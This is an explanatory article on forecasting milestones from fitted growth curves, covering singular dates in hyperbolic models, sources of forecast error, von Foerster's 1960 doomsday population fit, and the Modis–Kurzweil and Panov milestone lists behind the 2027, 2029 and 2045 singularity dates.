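# Forecasting technological milestones from fitted growth curves

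## How a growth curve yields a date

Growth-curve forecasting is a method for estimating when a technology, a population or an economy will reach some future level. A forecaster collects dated observations, picks an equation for how the quantity changes over time (the growth model), adjusts its constants (the parameters) until the curve runs close to the observations, and then extends the curve past the last observation. The observations can be measurements, such as population counts, or milestones, which are dated events that each count as one step of progress, such as the invention of writing or the sequencing of the human genome.

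People have used the method on oil production, epidemics, the spread of new products, world output and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. In its most famous use, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. No population can become infinite, so that date is a property of the equation, and a little algebra shows where it comes from.

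### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth a quantity x rises by a constant percentage:

dx/dt = k·x, with the solution x(t) = x₀·e^(k(t − t₀)).

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, x₀ is its value at a starting time t₀, and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69/k, so x doubles about every 35 years if k is 0.02 per year. The date at which x reaches a target level X is t = t₀ + ln(X/x₀)/k. This formula gives a date for any finite target, but x never becomes infinite at any date.

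Logistic growth adds a ceiling L:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L), with the solution x(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − tₘ))).

The midpoint tₘ is when x reaches half of L and growth starts to slow. While x is small compared with L, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. The curve reaches a target X below the ceiling L at t = tₘ + ln(X/(L − X))/k, but it never reaches a target at or above L.

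In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to x:

dx/dt = a·x², with the solution x(t) = 1/(a·(t* − t)).

The constant a sets the strength of the feedback, and t* is the singular date, at which the curve becomes infinite. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes the same solution as C/(t* − t), with C equal to 1/a. The curve reaches infinity in a finite time because the quantity doubles whenever the time remaining halves. With 100 years to go, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, then 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

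### Where the singular date comes from

The exponential and the hyperbola are both cases of one equation:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)

The number ε (epsilon) measures how far growth feeds on itself beyond a constant percentage. To solve the equation, move everything with x to one side and everything with t to the other,

x^(−(1+ε)) dx = a dt,

and integrate from the starting point to a later time t. For any ε other than zero, the result is

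x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − ε·a·(t − t₀).

Suppose ε is positive. The right-hand side starts above zero and falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at some point, and x^(−ε) goes to zero only as x goes to infinity. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

t* = t₀ + 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε).

If ε is zero, the left-hand side integrates to a logarithm instead, giving ln x = ln x₀ + a·(t − t₀). Growth is then exponential, so x stays finite at every date and there is no singular date. If ε is negative, growth is slower than exponential and x also stays finite.

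The term a·x₀^ε is the percentage growth rate at the start, so the time left is one divided by (ε times the current growth rate). A quantity growing at 2% a year has 50 years left if ε is 1, 100 years if ε is 0.5 and 500 years if ε is 0.1. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, stress that an arbitrarily small positive power is enough for a singular date. Some growth rates that rise more slowly than any positive power of x also give one. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes variants explored by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of x. The quantity stays finite forever if the growth rate is 1 + log x, but becomes infinite at a finite date if it is 1 + (log x)².

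Some economists reject the equation because it reaches infinity. Sandberg quotes a paper that accepts only the exponential case, on the grounds that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He objects that a growth model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and they merely mark the limits of where it applies. He thinks t* probably marks roughly when some factor missing from the equation will become important. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, however, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) see practically no link between the singular date and the time at which limits start to matter, because their equations contain no limiting factor. This seems right, and growth can slow long before the singular date. Johansen and Sornette put their singular date near 2052 while noting that the growth rate of world population had peaked in 1970.

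These equations are all continuous models, in which the quantity changes at every instant. A discrete model advances in steps, which either have a fixed length, such as a year, or run from one milestone to the next. A model with fixed-length steps has no singular date, because a quantity that starts finite is still finite after any finite number of steps.

### The straight-line test

For ε = 1 the solution rearranges to

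1/x = a·(t* − t).

On a plot of 1/x against time, a hyperbola is a falling straight line that reaches zero at t*, while an exponential flattens out and never reaches zero. A researcher can therefore use one graph to check the equation and read off the date. Yakovenko knows of no earlier demographic paper that used this plot, though physicists routinely plot the inverse of a quantity that diverges.

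A more common graph plots the logarithm of x against the logarithm of the time remaining until t*. Yakovenko considers it suitable for measuring the exponent but "problematic" for finding the date, because one has to choose t* before drawing the horizontal axis. Johansen and Sornette had this problem with population data up to 1998. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three dates captured the acceleration, though a later date fit the recent data better and the early data worse. When they used a computer to fit the date along with the exponent, they got 2078.

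In a plot of 1/x, a 20% error in an ancient estimate moves its point much further than a 20% error in a modern one, because old observations have small x and so large 1/x. An ordinary least-squares line will therefore mostly follow the old points, which are usually guesses.

### From a list of events to a rate

A list of milestones contains only dates, so the quantity to plot, x, has to be calculated from them. This is done by dividing one by the number of years between each milestone and the next. Two milestones 50 years apart give a milestone rate of 0.02 per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, credits this step to the physicist Alexander Panov; the inventor Ray Kurzweil had plotted the gaps themselves.

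If the milestone rate grows hyperbolically, with b in the place of a, the straight-line test applies to the gaps directly, since a gap is the inverse of a rate:

gap = b·(t* − t).

The slope b is then the share of the remaining time that each gap takes up. Korotayev fitted a curve to a list of milestones from the first stars to the present, which the physicist Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil made famous. His equation for the rate is 2.054/(t* − t), so b is 1/2.054, or about 0.49, and each gap takes up roughly half of the remaining time.

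Solving for the date gives

t* = t₀ + 1/(b × current rate) = t₀ + (last gap)/b,

where t₀ is the date that the forecaster assigns to the last gap. Bellina and colleagues applied this formula to the Modis–Kurzweil list. Their last gap is 45 years, they date it to its start in 1970, and their slope is 0.513, so t* is 1970 + 45/0.513, or about 2058.

Errors in the formula's inputs carry through to the date. An error in the last gap shifts the date by that error divided by the slope b, so it doubles when b is one half. A 10% error in b changes the time remaining by about 10%. Bellina and colleagues give their date an uncertainty of ±17.8 years, and the stated error in their slope (±0.007) accounts for little more than one year of it.

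An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose some technology has passed five milestones, in years 0, 80, 120, 140 and 150.

| Start of gap | Gap (years) | Milestone rate (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 | 80 | 0.0125 |
| Year 80 | 40 | 0.025 |
| Year 120 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Year 140 | 10 | 0.1 |

The gaps shrink linearly by 70 years over 140 years, so b is 70/140 = 0.5. The current rate, at year 140, is 0.1, so the singular date is year 140 + 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 160.

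Small changes to the data move t*, even with b left at 0.5. If a historian dates the last milestone to year 152 instead of year 150, the last gap becomes 12 years and t* moves to 164. If another historian keeps year 150 but adds a milestone in year 145, the last gap becomes 5 years and t* moves to 155. This second kind of change is hard to guard against. Sandberg warns that recent events may look more dramatic than distant ones, and that it is easy to pick data points, even unconsciously, that match one's expectations.

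### Three sources of error

**Uncertain parameters.** Even with the right equation, scattered data leave a range of possible values for the constants. In the example, a slope of 0.45 and a last gap of 12 years put t* at year 167, nearly 15 years after the last milestone. A slope of 0.55 and a last gap of 8 years put it at year 155, less than 7 years after the last milestone. New observations can also move the date a long way, which is known as endpoint sensitivity. If the sixth milestone arrives in year 162, the original singular date has already passed, and the formula with the same slope gives year 174.

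Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data from a logistic curve contain plenty of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint. They fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic repeatedly as cases came in. Until the real midpoint arrived, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the day of the forecast, so anyone relying on the fits would have kept predicting that the turning point was about to come.

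Fitting the wrong equation causes structural error. A fit's error bars do not include this error, because the software computes them on the assumption that the equation is true. For example, the gaps between the five invented milestones could shrink along the straight line until they reach ten years and then stay at ten. This rule matches every gap in the table exactly, as the hyperbola does, but it puts the next milestones in years 160, 170 and 180 and has no singular date.

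Sandberg and colleagues give a similar example for curves with a ceiling, in which growth is purely exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and then slows. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide at first, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements from that stretch could not distinguish them. A forecaster who fits a logistic equation to such data will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate comes from the choice of equation. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

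Faster growth does not make the equation easier to identify. *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (2008), a study of runaway prices, compares a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date with a double exponential (an exponential of an exponential), which never becomes infinite. The two curves are essentially indistinguishable until the time left before that date is about as short as the interval between data points, so forecasters usually can't tell whether such a date exists until just before it arrives.

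**Random timing.** Even if the forecaster has the right equation and slope, milestones do not arrive on schedule. The simplest assumption is that they occur at random at a steady average rate, like clicks from a radioactive source. If the average gap is ten years, half of all gaps will fall between 2.9 and 13.9 years, with a quarter shorter and a quarter longer. In the invented example, with b exactly 0.5, those two gaps give singular dates of year 146 and year 168, a difference due entirely to chance. A forecast based on one gap is subject to all of this randomness. Averaging over many gaps would reduce it, but the older gaps help only if the same equation has held throughout, and relying on that assumption reintroduces structural error.

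### What a high R² shows

Forecasters often defend a fitted date by showing how well the curve matches past data. They usually measure this with R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve reproduces, which runs from 0 to 1. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999 for his hyperbola and describes the fit as almost ideally accurate.

R² depends heavily on how wide a range the data cover. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless* shows this with simulated data. A straight line fitted over values of x from 1 to 10 had an R² of 0.94. When x ran only from 1 to 2, with the same underlying line and the same random errors, R² fell to 0.15, even though the average squared error of the fit was identical.

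In the Modis–Kurzweil list, as Bellina and colleagues reproduce it, the gaps between cosmic milestones range from 6 billion years down to 45 years, a span of about eight powers of ten. On a logarithmic axis covering that span, an error that doubled the last gap would move its point by less than 4% of the axis's length and barely change R². But it would also double the time remaining in the formula for t*, from 88 years to 175.

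Errors in the date are just as hard to see on the horizontal axis. Moving t* by 29 years changes the logarithm of the time remaining by about 0.001 for a milestone 10,000 years back. Of the list's 27 milestones, 19 are older than that and fit nearly as well with one date in this century as with another. Almost all of the information about t* must therefore come from the few recent points.

A high R² is also weak evidence for the equation. In another of the University of Virginia Library's simulations, a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve had an R² of 0.85. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) argues that on log-log plots a low R² can count against a power law, but a high one "tells us little" because other curves closely resemble power laws over many orders of magnitude. That paper is about how often values of different sizes occur, such as city sizes, rather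 than growth over time, but the same reasoning applies to growth data fitted with a straight line on two logarithmic axes. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) fitted city sizes this way and got R² values above 0.99, but its tests showed that the data were typically inconsistent with the model behind the fit.

Korotayev's 0.999 is evidence that, across billions of years, the gaps between milestones in the Modis–Kurzweil list shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining before the singular date. A plain exponential describes the gaps much worse. Whether the pattern belongs to history or to the way people remember it is a separate question. The pattern holds on a scale of powers of ten, but a forecast for this century needs to be accurate to within years. Korotayev's fit puts the singular date in 2029, while the fit by Bellina and colleagues to the same list puts it in 2058.

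## World population and the date 13 November 2026

The date comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science* that November. *Doomsday* starts from the usual population equation, in which the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that this rate falls as a population gets larger, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If the rate falls linearly as the population grows, the population follows a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

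Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. Creatures that can't communicate have to compete with each other, but people can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition faces smaller risks from its environment and may also live better, so the growth rate would rise with population. The authors put this forward tentatively and did not measure it. Their support for it was the long build-up of human societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. (The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a more specific link, from more people to more technology.)

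### The 1960 fit

In the notation used above, the proposal is that a population of N people grows at the rate a·N^ε, with ε positive. The solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^(1/ε),

where K is a constant that sets the scale. To estimate the constants, von Foerster and colleagues searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They threw out figures that seemed to be copies of one another, left 1958 itself out of the calculation, and fitted the rest by least squares:

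| Parameter | Fitted value | Stated error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular date t* | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| Scale K | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ± 0.14 × 10¹¹ |
| Exponent 1/ε | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. (The authors printed a doubling time of 0.445 times the time remaining, but their own formula gives 0.503.)

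The value 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, which is von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko calls the choice of day a joke, and the estimate's error of five and a half years either way is too large to single out a day.

Von Foerster and colleagues also argued that their extrapolation was short because it went only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true if one counts years from the birth of Christ. However, their curve doubles fewer than five times between then and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that, so almost all of the growth it describes comes after their last observation.

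### When the curve and the population parted

The table below puts mid-year dates into the fitted formula.

| Middle of | 1960 curve (billions) | World population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 3.6 | about 4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | under 8 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 |

The two oldest population figures are round numbers from sources of the time. *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (Keyfitz, 1977) stated in September 1976 that the world was just passing 4 billion, and the late-1990s Los Angeles Times article *25 Years After ‘Limits to Growth,’ the Earth Betters the Experts* forecast barely 6 billion for 2000. The other three figures rest on United Nations data. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), the UN chose 15 November 2022 as the day the population reached 8 billion. The curve gives 45 billion for that day.

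The latest figure, 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, comes from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses the UN's 2024 revision, so it is a two-year-old projection rather than a fresh count. The US Census Bureau's own estimate for the same month, in *World Population Day* (2026), is 8.2 billion. The difference of 100 million matters a little for one of the later fits, but not for a curve that gives 479 billion.

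For more than thirty years the curve looked too low. *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, lists two early checks in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The table also shows about 10% more people in 1975 than the formula gives. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the halfway point between the paper and its date at 1994 and says population was still ahead of schedule then. By 2000 it was a billion behind, so the two lines crossed in the second half of the 1990s.

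The growth rate had already fallen below what the curve required about twenty years earlier. Keyfitz noted in 1976 that, at the rate of the time, the population would reach about 15 billion by 2050. That rate was 1.8% a year, while the 1960 curve already required 2.0% and would require more every year after that. The actual growth rate had peaked in 1970. Population stayed above the curve for another two decades only because it had already risen above it. Anyone checking a growth model should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels, because the level can look fine long after the equation has stopped working.

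### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

Von Foerster and colleagues tested the singular date in their 1960 paper by estimating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it. They wrote that Charlemagne, given their equation and the population figures he could have had, would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They put the margin in 1960 at about 10 years. They did not print the calculations, which they described only as simple.

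These margins shrink mostly because the observers are closer to the date. Dividing each margin by the time left until 2027, with the three rulers placed at 800, 1600 and 1810, gives 24% for Charlemagne, 26% for Elizabeth, 14% for Napoleon and 15% for the paper itself. So a thousand years of extra data improved the relative accuracy by less than a factor of two. At 15%, a forecaster in mid-2020 would have claimed to know the date to within a year, even though the actual population was less than a third of the curve's value.

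The scoring of the test is also a problem, because "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" measured each ruler's error against 2027, its own fitted date, and not against something that had happened. At best, the test shows that population had followed one curve since Charlemagne. It can't show that the curve would continue.

Newer data cast doubt on the 1960 claim about how closely Charlemagne and Elizabeth could have predicted the date. Yakovenko fitted estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards and found that population growth up to 1700 follows a much slower curve, with a singular date in the year 3130. If his reconstruction is right, Charlemagne and Elizabeth would have been wrong by about 1,100 years even with good data, far outside the margins given in 1960. Population estimates for the distant past are rough, so the year 3130 deserves little trust, but it shows how much the old dates depend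 on which estimates one uses.

The singular date kept moving after 1960. For a simple hyperbola the time remaining is one divided by the growth rate, so every observed growth rate implies a date:

| Year | Actual growth per year | Growth on the 1960 curve | Singular date implied by actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2032 |
| 2000 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 2083 |
| 2026 | 0.83% | 268% | 2146 |

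The growth rates for 2000 and 2026 come from DataReportal and StatisticsTimes. The right-hand column is a check on the equation. If growth were hyperbolic, the implied date would be the same whatever year it was calculated from. Under exponential growth, the time remaining is constant, so the implied date moves one year later every year. Between 1976 and 2026 it moved 114 years later, more than two years per year, which happens only when the growth rate is falling.

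A date that moves like this carries no information about a future event. It only restates the current growth rate, so 2146 is no more credible than 2027. Full refits, which use the whole history and not just the latest rate, also give different dates. Bellina and colleagues got about 2084, later than either of Johansen and Sornette's dates. The programme for the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, which Yakovenko organised for 12 and 13 November 2026 in Vienna, lists "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" among its topics.

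### A peak in place of the infinity

Yakovenko has made the most thorough attempt to rescue the curve. He divides the past 12,000 years into stages, with population growing exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling roughly every 1,900 years, and then somewhat faster than exponentially until 1700. Around that year the number of people added annually rose about fourfold relative to the old trend, and growth became hyperbolic with t* = 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This correlation fits his explanation, but medicine, trade and other things that grew with industry could show a similar one.

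After 2000 the data leave the hyperbola, and Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak. Close to the present, his formula is

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²).

C is the scale constant, and τ (tau) is a cutoff time, which he estimates at 32 years. When t* is centuries away, τ² hardly matters and the formula is nearly the same as the old hyperbola. At t* the first term is zero, so the population is C/τ, or 8.23 billion, and after t* it falls. He suggests that the cutoff exists because the characteristic time of growth, which keeps shrinking on a hyperbola, can't become much shorter than a human life. In his formula it never drops below 2τ, or 64 years.

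The formula fits the data since 1700 fairly well, including the recent slowdown. But the date t* = 2030 depends heavily on the shape of the cutoff. On a plot of 1/N, the cutoff always lifts the curve above the straight line, so the line must pass below the data points, and Yakovenko says this pushes the date early. With t* at 2040 or 2050, he could still fit the data up to 2000 decently, but no value of τ then matched the data after 2000.

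With his constants, the underlying hyperbola already gives 8.7 billion for the middle of 2000, when the real figure was about 6 billion. The difference is hard to see on his graph of 1/N, where the two values are 0.11 and 0.17 on an axis that has to reach 1.7 to show the year 1700. The cutoff therefore had a large effect well before 2000, and it would be misleading to say that population followed a hyperbola towards 2030 and left it only at the last moment.

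The Russian physicist S. P. Kapitza applied a cutoff to the number of people added each year instead of to the population. In his model, the population grows fastest at t* and then levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects this because annual additions have already peaked, whereas the hyperbola gives a t* of 2030. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 2030 date comes from a fit that includes Yakovenko's own cutoff.

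The peak also follows from the formula, not from any observed decline. The formula uses only the square of the time to t*, so the curve after 2030 mirrors the curve before it. It gives 5.82 billion for both 1998 and 2062, so world population would have to fall by 2.4 billion between 2030 and 2062.

For the middle of 2026, the formula gives a population of 8.18 billion, growing at 0.34% a year. The UN series, as StatisticsTimes reports it, has 8.30 billion and 0.83%, which puts the population above the predicted maximum four years early. This doesn't quite refute the formula, because Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's in recent years, and the Census Bureau's rounded 8.2 billion agrees with his figure. The growth rate is the more serious problem, because it would have to fall to zero within four years for the formula to hold.

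Demographers expect the peak much later. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports the UN's projection of a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau projects 10.6 billion in 2092. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its projected peak closer, and the UN lowered its projection for 2100 by 700 million within a decade. He also says that a delay of ten or twenty years would not change his main findings. But it would change the date of the peak, which is where his forecast differs from the UN's.

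### Were the parameters wrong, or the equation?

One could argue that the 1960 equation was sound and only its constants were wrong. Changes in its parameters can offset one another more than the stated errors suggest. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the model, notes that a singular date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit. That date is later than the original 2026.87 by 13 times the stated error.

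No choice of a and positive ε can make the equation fit the data since 1976, though, because the growth rate it gives always rises with the population. Since then, the population has doubled from 4 billion to more than 8 billion, and its growth rate has fallen by half. This mismatch is structural error, which the ± 5.50 years in the 1960 paper did not include.

The growth rate fell mainly because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food. The demographer Joel Cohen made this point to the Los Angeles Times and gave women's education and paid work as the key reason. In 1970 there were 37 economically active women for every 100 economically active men, and by 1990 there were 62. The newspaper's article also mentions China's one-child policy and foreign aid for family planning. *End of the world in 2026?* instead says the equation lacked a limit on resources, like the limit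 in a logistic curve.

*Weltbevölkerungstag*, a German news-agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung, puts the world average at four children per woman in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 now. Population still grows because the large generations born earlier are reaching the age at which people have children, and because people live longer. An equation whose only variable is the number of people leaves out birth rates, age structure and lifespan. It gives the same forecast for a world of large young families as for an equally populous world of small families and many young adults, although their populations would change very differently.

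The mechanism proposed in 1960 may have been partly right. Von Foerster and colleagues predicted that technology would keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations, and mass starvation did not stop the growth. But they assumed that people would keep having as many children as they became safer and richer, or at least enough to keep the growth rate rising.

### Whether it was a warning

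Defenders of the paper usually say that nobody meant the date literally. The paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published in the same year, reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to get attention for birth control. He wanted a control mechanism, which he called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population at a chosen level. When critics wrote to *Science*, the authors eventually replied with an article whose title separated "projections" from "forecasts", as Umpleby's bibliography records.

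World fertility is now close to what von Foerster and colleagues recommended. They asked for a birth rate of about half its 1960 level and families with just over two children, and the average is now 2.2 children per woman. The paper probably doesn't deserve credit for this, since the causes that Cohen lists would have operated without it. But a successful warning prevents the disaster it predicts, so the fact that the population isn't approaching infinity doesn't by itself show that the warning was a mistake.

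The defence is less convincing for the date. In the same paper, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they offered the Charlemagne test as evidence that the extrapolation was reliable. They were presenting the date as a forecast. A warning that growth can't keep accelerating depends only on the sign of ε, and it would have been just as strong with a date of 2010 or 2060. The error of ± 5.50 years added nothing to the warning and made the forecast look far more precise than it was.

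## Lists of great milestones and the dates 2027, 2029 and 2045

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted their curve to population estimates. Nobody has a comparable measurement of progress in general, so people who want to fit a curve to the whole of history have used lists of its turning points. The two lists that have become standard are the Modis–Kurzweil list, which Modis first published in 2002, and Panov's list, which he presented in Moscow in 2003. Hyperbolas fitted to these lists give singular dates of 2029 and 2027 respectively, within about two years of the population curve's date.

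### How Modis and Panov made their lists

Modis started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had drawn up. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combines 13 data sets, the thirteenth Modis's own, with 302 dates in all. The others include a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, a list supplied by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year.

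Because the dates in these lists differed, Modis plotted all 302 dates on a histogram whose time buckets get longer further into the past. He chose the bucket lengths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang when he used the list in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), so the Modis–Kurzweil list has 27.

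To turn dates into a quantity, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is proportional to one divided by that time, so his "complexity" is simply the rate at which milestones occur.

*Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) lists what Panov calls biospheric revolutions, beginning with the origin of life. He took the early ones from palaeontology. For human history, he followed the periods of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Kapitza, whose population model is described above. Panov admits that there is no exact method for choosing the revolutions, and he thinks each date could safely move by up to 30% of its distance from the present. The English paper has 19 entries, and a Russian version from the same year adds a twentieth,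 dated 1991.

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, prints both lists in full. These are some of the entries:

| Modis–Kurzweil list | Years before 2000 | Panov's list | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of life, formation of the Earth | 4 billion | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion, first trees, reptiles | 430 million | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago |
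| Asteroid collision, first primates | 54.6 million | Mammals replace dinosaurs | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools, first humans | 2.2 million | First stone tools | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | Food production | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Printing, the scientific method | 539 | Printing, manufacture | 1450–1550 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 225 | Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 |
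| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | (no entry) | |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, global information | 1991 |

Many of Modis's entries combine events that are far apart in time. His date for the Cambrian explosion is about 100 million years later than Panov's because he groups it with the first trees and reptiles. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) puts agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago, while Korotayev reverses the two. The swap doesn't change the fitted curve, which uses only the dates.

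### Korotayev's fit

Korotayev used the same procedure for both lists in his 2018 re-analysis. He divided one by the length of each gap in years to get a milestone rate, and assigned that rate to the date at which the gap began, so the gap from 1950 to 1995 gives 0.022 milestones per year for 1950. He then replaced the dates with the number of years remaining until t*, fitted a power law to the rates, and chose the t* that gave the best least-squares fit.

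| List | Fitted milestone rate | Exponent before rounding to 1 | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 2.054/(2029 − t) | 1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886/(2027 − t) | 1.01 | 0.9991 |

With the numerator rounded to 2, the formula for the Modis–Kurzweil list gives one milestone per century around 1829 (200 years before t*), one per millennium around the year 29, and one per million years about two million years ago.

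Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential, which Korotayev calls a mistake. The exponential and hyperbolic descriptions are closer than that suggests, because a milestone rate that grows exponentially with the number of milestones grows hyperbolically with time. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the rate doubles with each milestone. But the gaps add up to a finite time, as in the invented example above, so infinitely many milestones fall before a finite date, the accumulation point.

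Panov had fitted his own list by assuming that the time remaining shrinks by a constant factor from each milestone to the next. He got a factor of 2.67 ± 0.15 and an accumulation point of 2004 ± 15 years. Korotayev's hyperbola, fitted to essentially the same list, gives 2027. Changing the fitting method therefore moved the date by 23 years, more than the error Panov gave.

### A slowdown, or a threshold in 2045

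Korotayev reads the singular date t*, 2029, as a sign that history is near an inflection point, after which the pace of change will fall for a long time. He does not expect progress to become infinite then. He argues by analogy with world population, which followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s, when its growth began to slow. He thinks the milestones have done the same, with the slowdown starting a few decades before the singular date. Other writers on the same lists, such as the historian Akop Nazaretyan, read the curve as turning vertical around the middle of the century.

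Korotayev's reading is more plausible than a literal infinity, but it doesn't come from his fit. A hyperbola has no inflection point, and the evidence for a slowdown comes from outside the lists, mainly from population and economic growth. The milestones can't settle the question because they point in both directions. The gap that began in 1950 lasted 45 years when his formula predicts 38, which suggests a slowdown, but the gap that began in 1900 lasted 50 years when the formula predicts 63.

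Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on the exponential growth of computing power per dollar, which he extended into the future in his 2005 book. As Korotayev points out, he never extrapolated the milestone curve by any formal method. He chose 2045 as the year in which newly built machine intelligence would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. The date therefore depends on the threshold he picked. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times lower brings the date forward by ten years, to 2035.

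Kurzweil has also named 2029, and Korotayev notes that this matches his own fit. However, he explains in a footnote that 2029 is the year by which Kurzweil expects people to become immortal. That forecast is not based on the gaps between milestones, so the match is a coincidence.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the list that Kurzweil borrowed. He fitted the milestone rate with an exponential and also with the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of logistic growth:

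rate = M·k / [(1 + e^(−k(n − n₀)))·(1 + e^(k(n − n₀)))]

Here n is the number of the milestone, not the year, and n₀ is the midpoint, where the rate peaks. M sets the height of the curve and k its steepness. Modis estimated n₀ = 27.89, which falls between the DNA milestone (number 27) and the internet milestone (number 28) and corresponds to about 1990. On this fit, milestones have been becoming less frequent since then.

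Goodness-of-fit tests gave the logistic curve a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%, which is not low enough to reject it. A direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly, because its one extra parameter lowers the misfit (chi-squared) from 28.3 to 20.2. But nearly all of this improvement comes from the most recent gap, which is 45 years in the list, 42 on the logistic and about 29 on the exponential. The choice between the exponential's endless acceleration and the logistic's long decline therefore depends on one gap whose error bar is assumed. Modis had only one entry for each milestone of the last hundred years, so he could not calculate an error from the spread of dates and used the average error of the other milestones.

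In 2024 Modis printed the dates that each curve gives for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

(The 2002 paper has 2038, 2083 and 2152 for the first three logistic dates. It uses the same gaps but counts them from 2000 instead of from the last milestone in 1995.)

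All five dates predicted by the exponential curve have passed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his original paper, Modis (2020) said that three milestones were due by then and none had appeared. In 2024 he said the same of all five. The exponential forecast failed by more than five milestones, because its gaps shrink so fast that infinitely many should have arrived by about 2021. But its failure is weak evidence for the logistic curve, because any slower pattern would also fit the absence of milestones. Constant gaps of 45 years, for example, would have produced none between 1995 and 2024.

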